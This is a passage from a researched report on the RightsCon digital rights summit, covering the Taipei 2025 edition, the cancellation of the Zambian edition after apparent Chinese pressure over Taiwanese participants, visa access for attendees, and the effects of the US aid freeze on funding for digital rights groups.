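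China bases its own case on sovereignty. Presenting a Chinese position paper to a new UN body on cybersecurity, spokesperson Lin Jian said that countries have the right to choose their own path in developing AI and other digital technology, and that nobody should force them to take sides, according to China's Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 22, 2026* (2026). This appeals to governments that do not want to depend on American or Chinese companies. But the rights in Lin's summary belong to countries, while ARTICLE 19 is concerned with people whose own government threatens their rights.

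Participants in Taipei also discussed another threat at length, the United States. At a panel on 27 February about working conditions for activists, Quinn McKew, ARTICLE 19's executive director, said that Serbian authorities were raiding the offices of four non-governmental organisations. The authorities justified the raids by citing Trump administration officials, who had called the American aid agency USAID fundamentally fraudulent. Ashnah Kalemera of CIPESA, which works on internet policy in East and Southern Africa, described the same problem in Africa, according to *At RightsCon, Human Rights and Democracy Advocates Grapple With Profound Change* (Hendrix, 2025). Repressive governments there have long called such organisations foreign agents, and the cuts to American aid let them say they had been right.

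In Serbia, Washington's words were probably more a pretext than a cause, since a government that wants to raid its critics can usually find a reason. A pretext from Washington is still useful because American diplomats then find it awkward to protest. The discussion must also have been uncomfortable for the hosts. Some of the experts Hendrix heard in Taipei thought that, at best, democracy advocates could no longer trust the United States, on which Taiwan relies for weapons and for help against a Chinese attack.

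### What the location cost and gained

No Chinese attempt to obstruct the Taipei summit has come to light. RightsCon director Nikki Gladstone called the pressure her team met in Zambia a year later "absolutely unprecedented", according to Focus Taiwan's *Excluding Taiwanese, moderating China content 'a red line': RightsCon* (2026). Her description suggests that nothing comparable had happened in Taipei. A member of the Open Culture Foundation offered an explanation in the same article: China has always wanted to block Taiwan's international participation but has not always had enough leverage over other governments. Taiwan's own government, the one least likely to help Beijing, issued the visas for the Taipei summit.

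China can still put pressure on the guests. In June 2026 it barred several New Zealand lawmakers who had visited Taiwan, and spokesperson Mao Ning warned that anyone who oversteps on the issue "must pay the price", according to China's Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 4, 2026* (2026). That October it announced countermeasures against Paraguay's technology minister and Belize's foreign minister, partly over visits to Taiwan, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 12, 2026* (2026). Neither case involved RightsCon, but both show that an official who accepts an invitation to Taipei takes a risk that would not arise in Brussels or Toronto.

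Another drawback of the location was that Taiwan applies special entry rules to people with Chinese, Hong Kong and Macau passports. But Taiwan benefited from having diplomats from countries that do not recognise it hold meetings in its capital over the four days. Taiwanese activists could also attend without needing a foreign government's permission to enter, and the importance of this became clear with the next edition.

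### The cancellation in Zambia

Access Now had promised in 2023 to bring RightsCon back to Africa. It chose Zambia in 2024 and signed a public agreement with the country's Ministry of Technology and Science the following year. The summit was due to run in Lusaka, the capital, from 5 to 8 May 2026, and Access Now expected more than 2,600 people in person and 1,100 online. The Open Culture Foundation estimated that about five Taiwanese participants planned to travel there.

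Access Now's *A statement to our community* (2026) gives the organisers' account. On 26 April a government press release endorsed the summit. The next day the ministry phoned to say that Chinese diplomats were putting pressure on Zambia because Taiwanese participants planned to attend in person. Soon afterwards, immigration officers were telling people arriving in the country that RightsCon was not going ahead. On 28 April, a public holiday, an official phoned to say that the summit would be cancelled or postponed, and asked for the programme and the list of participants. State-owned media announced a "postponement" at 9:33 that evening.

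On 29 April the ministry invited the organisers to a meeting, which never took place, and later sent a letter over WhatsApp that did not mention Taiwan. Access Now says several sources informally told it the real conditions, which were to moderate certain topics and exclude "communities at risk", including Taiwanese participants, both in person and online. Access Now refused and told people not to travel. Gladstone told Focus Taiwan that people who had spoken to Zambian officials said the pressure also included calls to tone down sessions that conflicted with Beijing's position on Taiwan.

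Zambia's public explanation changed several times. The technology minister first cited "pending administrative and security clearances" for some speakers, according to Human Rights Watch's *Zambia summit on human rights technology effectively canceled* (2026). The government then said it needed fuller disclosure of the topics to ensure the event matched Zambia's "national values". A month later Thabo Kawana, the information ministry's top civil servant, conceded to Heard (*RightsCon*, 2026) that "diplomatic sensitivities" had emerged shortly before the event. He called the postponement precautionary and denied that external pressure drives Zambia's decisions.

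The Chinese Embassy in Zambia had not answered questions from Taiwan's Central News Agency by 8 May. Beijing was more open about a related dispute in late April, when Seychelles, Mauritius and Madagascar refused to let Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, fly over their territory on his way to Eswatini, Taiwan's only ally in Africa. China's foreign ministry welcomed the refusals, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. So China was already publicly pressing African governments over Taiwan in the week before the phone call in Lusaka.

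### Chinese pressure or Zambian politics?

Some people doubted that China was to blame. According to Lingua Sinica, Eric Olander of the China Global South Project, which follows China's relations with developing countries, objected that human rights groups had accused China without evidence. The Zambian historian Sishuwa Sishuwa went further in an interview with Heard, calling Chinese pressure an "excuse". Parliament, next to the conference centre, was then considering at least 70 bills, some of them repressive. With an election due in August, thousands of visiting activists denouncing those bills would have embarrassed the government.

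Access Now's claim rests mostly on what one ministry told it by phone, but the claim has some independent support. The Zambian news site News Diggers cited its own "well-placed sources", who said the government had cancelled because Taiwanese delegates might criticise China in a venue China had donated. That report appeared the day before Access Now's full statement, according to Tech Policy Press' *RightsCon canceled after Zambia requires full alignment with national values*. Kawana's phrase "diplomatic sensitivities" also fits Access Now's claim better than it fits Sishuwa's. It would also be strange for the government to invent Chinese pressure as an excuse and then deny that pressure in public.

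Timing is the main weakness of a purely domestic explanation. The government had known about the election and the nature of the conference for months, and it was still endorsing the event on 26 April. Gladstone told Daily Maverick (2026) that purely local concerns would have surfaced earlier. Gbenga Sesan's Paradigm Initiative held a similar digital rights forum in Zambia in 2025 with government support. Sesan told Heard that the forum had included sessions on lesbian, bisexual and transgender people without trouble, and guessed that it was treated differently because it posed no threat to China. The comparison is useful, but 2025 was not an election year.

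China had the means to apply pressure. According to Just Security's *In Addition to Chinese Pressure, a Backsliding Democracy May Explain Zambia's Decision*, Zambia owes China $5.7 billion, more than it owes any other official creditor, and exported over $5.6 billion of goods to China in 2025, mostly copper. In April 2026 a Chinese state company agreed to invest $1.5 billion in Zambian power generation. Talks with the United States on a health agreement had stalled, reportedly because it wanted access to minerals and data in return for HIV assistance. Anja Kovacs, a researcher at a Canadian think tank, suggested to Heard that a government in this position might find it easier to lose a conference attended mostly by foreigners than money it needs for its own people.

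Sishuwa's argument is much stronger as an explanation of why Zambia gave in so readily. Just Security describes arrests of opposition figures and journalists before the election, and two cyber laws from 2025 that officials could use against online speech. A government with that record risked less by sending the activists home. Its later behaviour is consistent with this. After the election, the authorities shut down a protest planned by opponents of an apparent campaign to extend the president's term, according to Human Rights Watch's *Zambia* (2026).

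The most recent study, Hangwei Li's *Why Zambia Cancelled RightsCon* (2026), combines the two explanations. Written for the German research project Megatrends Afrika, it examines how Chinese diplomatic pressure over Taiwanese participation interacted with domestic politics and shrinking online freedom ahead of the election. This is the most plausible reading. Chinese pressure probably triggered the reversal, and the government's own dislike of scrutiny made it easier to comply.

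It remains unclear how much China asked Zambia to do. When the Nepalese government ordered Kathmandu University to abandon a major conference on Tibet in August 2026, many people assumed that Beijing had demanded it. Barnett, in *Cross-border Interference or Garbled Messaging*, thinks Nepal may have misread Chinese signals and gone further than it had to. Zambia may have done the same. The ministry's first call concerned a handful of Taiwanese visitors, and by the following evening the government had called off an event for 3,700 people.

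### After Lusaka

Taiwan's foreign ministry condemned the cancellation as transnational repression, in which a state acts beyond its own borders to silence critics or exclude groups, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. Taiwanese groups were less surprised. The Open Culture Foundation told Focus Taiwan that it would keep its general approach to working abroad but assess conditions in each country more carefully. Yen Chen-shen, a political scientist in Taipei, expected Taiwan to face the same problem more often in countries that depend economically on China.

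Access Now wants to hold RightsCon in regions that other conferences neglect, but if it insists that Taiwanese participants be welcome, as it should, it will have fewer African hosts to choose from, and those it chooses may change their minds late. Angola, Ethiopia and Kenya all owe China more than Zambia does, according to Just Security.

After more than 1,400 people answered a survey, Access Now announced a 24-hour online summit with no host country for 22 September 2026. Its staff selected the sessions from the Lusaka programme. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, and the Swedish aid agency Sida supported the plan, according to RightsCon (2026).

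## Who could attend and what kept others away

A host government had disrupted Access Now's plans before Zambia did. Visa problems kept out more than 300 people who had planned to attend the June 2023 summit in San José, Costa Rica.

### What went wrong in Costa Rica

Access Now had arranged with the Costa Rican authorities for participants to get visas on arrival. The arrangement failed, and shortly before the event Costa Rica ended visa-free entry for citizens of one country, according to an open letter from RightsCon (2023). Most of the people shut out came from the Global Majority. The event had 2,871 in-person participants.

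Obioma Adesewa Okonkwo, a Nigerian lawyer due to speak, applied for a visa several months ahead, heard nothing and cancelled her trip. Her application was eventually rejected. Nanjala Nyabola, a Kenyan member of Access Now's board, wrote that border agents had picked out many Black and brown participants and detained them for up to three hours, and that some were later deported, as Rappler reported.

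The organisers apologised and promised to be more open about how they choose locations, redesign their travel fund and rethink their visa support. That November they held five consultation calls about travel to the next summit, at that time planned for South Korea. Participants described consulates that refused visas without giving reasons, and the difficulty of applying from a country with no embassy. They asked for early decisions, clear guidance in one place, a local partner and a formal arrangement with the host government, according to RightsCon's summary of the calls.

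Access Now then moved the summit to Taiwan. The full announcement from RightsCon gives Taiwan's online visa process for conference participants as a main reason for the choice, though the version APC reposted leaves out visas. Taiwan had a special conference visa that people could apply for without visiting an embassy, and South Korea had no equivalent. Taiwan's general entry rules were stricter on paper. South Korea would have required visas from nationals of 86 countries, while Taiwan admits nationals of only 65 without a visa and requires some kind of permission from those of well over 100 others.

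### The routes into Taiwan

How hard it was to enter depended on a participant's passport and, for many, on where they lived. RightsCon's *Visa Information* set out these routes:

| Passport | Route | Usual processing time |
|---|---|---|
| 65 visa-exempt countries | No visa | – |
| Cambodia, India, Indonesia, Laos, Myanmar, Vietnam | Online travel authorisation certificate, if the applicant meets certain conditions | 24 hours |
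| 19 countries, including Colombia, Peru, Türkiye and Saudi Arabia | eVisa, an online visa | 5–10 working days |
| Other countries, for people living where Taiwan has a mission | Visitor visa from the mission | 5–10 working days, sometimes longer |
| Other countries, for people living where Taiwan has no mission | eVisa with an eCode | About four weeks |
| China, Hong Kong, Macau | Entry and exit permit | "Lengthy" |

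Only two African countries, Burkina Faso and Mauritius, were on the ordinary eVisa list, and none was on the list for the 24-hour certificate. Most African participants therefore had to either apply online with an eCode from Taiwan's consular bureau or go through a Taiwanese mission, an office that does an embassy's work, usually under another name. The mission might call them in for an interview.

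Taiwan had a mission in South Africa, but it faced possible relocation because the South African government wanted it out of the capital, Pretoria. Access Now therefore advised participants living in South Africa to use the eCode route, as if Taiwan had no mission there.

Access Now urged people with Chinese, Hong Kong or Macau passports to register by 15 October 2024, more than four months before the summit, and offered them individual help. It did not say how long their permits would take to process. Some may also have worried about how the Chinese authorities would react if they attended a conference supported by Taiwan's government. No first-hand account of a refusal, a long wait or later trouble has come to light from these applicants. This is weak evidence that they had no problems, because the people at most risk would have had the most reason to keep quiet.

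### One eCode application, step by step

Activists in countries without a Taiwanese mission could submit the eCode form until Friday 20 December 2024. They had to register for the summit first, because the form asked for an order number, and their passports had to be valid for six months after the planned date of entry.

Access Now's staff checked each form and passed requests in batches to Taiwan's digital ministry, MODA. Access Now did not say how long this stage took, so this example assumes the batch was sent on Monday 23 December. MODA took three to seven days to check the details, so it would finish by 30 December. The consular bureau typically needed five working days to issue the code, which would be ready around 7 January, allowing for the New Year holiday. Access Now would then email the code to the activist, who would use it to apply for the visa. The Taiwanese mission responsible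 for their country typically took two weeks to handle the application, so the visa would arrive around 22 January.

The stages after batching take 24 to 28 days in total, which would have left this applicant a sensible margin of about a month before the opening on 24 February. But each stage could overrun, and the mission could ask for more documents or an interview. The eCode saved people a journey to a mission, but a mission still had to approve them. Applicants might also have to show proof of flight and hotel bookings before they knew whether they could go. Access Now suggested refundable tickets, which usually cost more.

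Some visa cases ran late. In Access Now's outcomes report, one participant, whose route is unknown, thanked the team for help with a visa "at the very last hour".

### What the help amounted to

According to the same report, Access Now issued 746 invitation letters for visa applications and helped 362 people through the eCode process, slightly more than the number shut out of Costa Rica. The report gives the 362 as 12% of in-person participants, but by its own count of 3,249 the share is 11%.

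It is also unclear whether all 362 got visas. Access Now says in one place that it supported them in applying and in another that it helped them obtain visas. It has not published how many people were refused visas, by this route or any other, or how many gave up. No first-hand account of a refused visa for Taipei has surfaced. After Costa Rica, participants complained publicly within weeks, so a failure on that scale in Taipei would probably have become known, though a few dozen refusals might not have.

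The travel fund, which Access Now calls the Community Support Fund, paid out $216,656 to 126 people from 62 countries. Access Now says it doubled its investment in the fund, but the amount paid out rose by 72% from the $126,083 that RightsCon reports for 86 people for Costa Rica. The money now covered visa fees and a daily allowance as well as flights and hotels. The average of about $1,700 a person would not have covered much of a long-haul trip.

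Applicants to the fund had to belong to an underrepresented group, work in civil society, have ties to a Global Majority country and show financial need. Only one person per organisation could receive support, and speakers and session organisers had priority. Participants in the consultation calls had also suggested giving priority to people who missed Costa Rica because of the visa failure, but the published criteria did not include this. They had asked Access Now to say how many people applied. The outcomes report does not include the number, so outsiders cannot tell how much need the fund left unmet.

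### Who came from where

Access Now says 60% of participants came from the Global Majority, up from 52% in Costa Rica. Shafiq also believed that easier visas had brought more of them. Access Now's regional figures, which combine online and in-person participants, complicate this:

| Region | Costa Rica, 2023 | Taipei, 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 1,036 | 522 | −50% |
| Asia Pacific | 856 | 1,839 | +115% |
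| Europe | 2,023 | 1,061 | −48% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1,863 | 763 | −59% |
| Middle East and North Africa | 337 | 244 | −28% |
| North America | 2,220 | 1,217 | −45% |

The 60% figure is almost exactly the combined share of participants from Africa, Asia Pacific, Latin America and the Middle East. It therefore seems to include everyone from Asia Pacific, including Taiwanese participants, the second-largest national group. The combined share of the other three regions fell from 39% to 27%, and Africa's share fell from 12% to 9%.

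The higher Global Majority share is poor evidence that the visa work opened the summit to Africans. A summit in Asia will naturally attract more Asians, just as the one in Costa Rica attracted more Latin Americans, and Access Now had set out to reach countries such as Indonesia, Myanmar and Thailand. Access Now has not published in-person numbers by region, which would settle the matter. More Africans may well have attended in Taipei than in San José, even though far fewer joined online.

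Online attendance fell by 55%, from 5,466 to 2,440. Access Now blames "online fatigue", which it says other conferences have also noticed. The time difference probably contributed, since an afternoon session in Taipei is in the middle of the night in the Americas. Some of the 2023 online audience had wanted to attend in person, including Okonkwo, who had asked to join online after giving up on a visa. But even if all 300 or so people kept out of Costa Rica had watched from home, they would account for only a tenth of the fall.

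The decline matters less if Kathryn Nwajiaku-Dahou of ODI, a British think tank, is right that the real political work at conferences happens in the corridors. If so, attending online was never much of a substitute for being there, even for people who could not get a visa. It may still be the only safe option for people whose governments would punish them for travelling.

Holding the summit in Zambia was supposed to help Africans attend more than any visa scheme could. Dad saw the move to Africa as a chance to correct the exclusions of 2023. Instead, after the dispute over Taiwanese participants, roughly 100 people who had already travelled held informal meetings in Lusaka, and many African participants were left with non-refundable tickets.

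### The American aid freeze

A lack of money also kept people away from Taipei. On 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, President Trump signed an order freezing American foreign aid. Four days later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio halted work already under way, according to Ms. Magazine's *The U.S. Aid Freeze*. ProPublica reported that aid groups across the world received emails telling them to stop work immediately while officials spent 90 days reviewing whether their programmes fitted the administration's agenda. The United States had been giving about $60 billion a year in non-military aid, far more than any other country.

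The freeze came a month before the summit. Access Now reports a noticeable increase in cancellations, switches from in-person to online attendance, and fewer registrations than it had expected, but gives no numbers. Partner organisations helped it provide emergency funding to some of the people affected, though it does not say how many people or how much money. The freeze cannot explain the whole shortfall, because online attendance fell furthest short of the organisers' forecast even though the freeze led some people to move online.

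The eCode process for visas had closed by late January. A group that lost its travel budget could then no longer send a colleague who was cheaper to send or better placed to attend if that colleague needed an eCode.

Some participants learned in Taipei that their grants had been cancelled, according to Hendrix. On 26 February, the third day of the conference, the Jesuit Refugee Service heard that the State Department had terminated five of its nine agreements for work with refugees, America Magazine reported. It is an aid group, not a digital rights organisation, but its case shows how suddenly the terminations came. Rubio later cancelled 83% of USAID's programmes.

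### How much money the field lost

Estimates of the lost funding measure very different things. At a session on funding in Taipei, Debora Zamd of the Human Rights Funders Network compared $223.3 billion in worldwide foreign aid in 2023 with an estimated $78 billion of cuts in 2025, or about a third, according to Shafiq. Her figures cover all aid, including food and vaccines, and the cuts were a forecast. Aid actually fell by almost a quarter in 2025, the largest annual drop on record, according to ARTICLE 19's *International Impact Report 2025*.

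Another expert in Taipei, whom Hendrix does not name, estimated that human rights and democracy work had lost more than $10 billion over ten years. That figure would include a longer decline in private giving. The Open Society Foundations had made substantial cuts, and the Wellspring Philanthropic Fund had announced that it would close.

The American cuts to digital rights funding alone probably total hundreds of millions of dollars, though a full tally is difficult, according to *100 Days of Trump* (Jahangir, 2025). The Tech Global Institute found that 71% of digital rights organisations in Global Majority countries had scaled back their programmes by April 2025. Among African organisations affected by the cuts, 92% had reduced their activities and nearly 35% had laid off staff, according to a survey by CIPESA, the African internet policy group.

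Freedom House, an American non-profit, lost a grant that covered half the annual budget of *Freedom on the Net*, its study of internet freedom around the world. Abrupt cancellations could also expose small organisations to lawsuits, because failing to pay staff or contractors may breach local employment or contract law. Usama Khilji of Bolo Bhi, a Pakistani digital rights group, complained to Jahangir that staff in the Global South had lost their jobs without notice while labour laws protected colleagues in the United States.

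### Where else the money might come from

Participants in Taipei agreed that they needed new sources of money and discussed pooling resources and reducing duplicated work. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights thought a little budget pressure could make groups more resourceful, but cuts this deep could be a "death knell" for many. Zamd argued that philanthropy did not have enough money to fill the gap without completely new strategies. EFF also expected other funders to struggle to fill it, but urged them to try. Britain and the Netherlands, which might have helped, had announced cuts of their own.

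Timnit Gebru questioned this way of raising money, saying that activists wait for people to become billionaires by doing things the activists oppose, and then hope for donations. Gebru suggested earning money through consulting or other work. This would give groups more independence, but it suits those with skills that somebody will pay for. A helpline for harassed journalists, for example, would struggle to charge the people who most need it. Phet Sayo of EngageMedia, a non-profit with partners in Bangladesh and Cambodia, told Jahangir that charging for services was not viable for most organisations. Sayo said some groups were even considering Chinese funding.

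Technology companies have money to offer, but Sabhanaz Rashid Diya of the Tech Global Institute warned that groups with few other sources of funding would find it harder to stay independent of these companies. Her warning also applies to RightsCon, which takes corporate sponsorship.

### What has happened to the funding since

Funding has not returned in its earlier form. APC's *Annual Report 2025* describes a year in which funding was uncertain and the network had to support affected members. Tech Policy Press reported that the collapse of funding still dominated the main discussions at a later gathering of digital rights groups.

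Some of the State Department's human rights money survives, but officials want to use it differently. Staff used to study abuses under the most repressive governments and then hold an open competition for grants. Barry-Jester and Lerner (2026) report in *Trump Officials Want to Use Human Rights Aid* that in 2026 Trump appointees gave staff a list of organisations to fund and proposed at least a dozen grants without the normal bidding. Groups under consideration included a British free-speech organisation that has fought bans on "gay conversion therapy" and an Afrikaner group whose leader wants self-government for white Afrikaners in South Africa. A new programme would offer $4.9 million to build "civilizational self-confidence in Europe".
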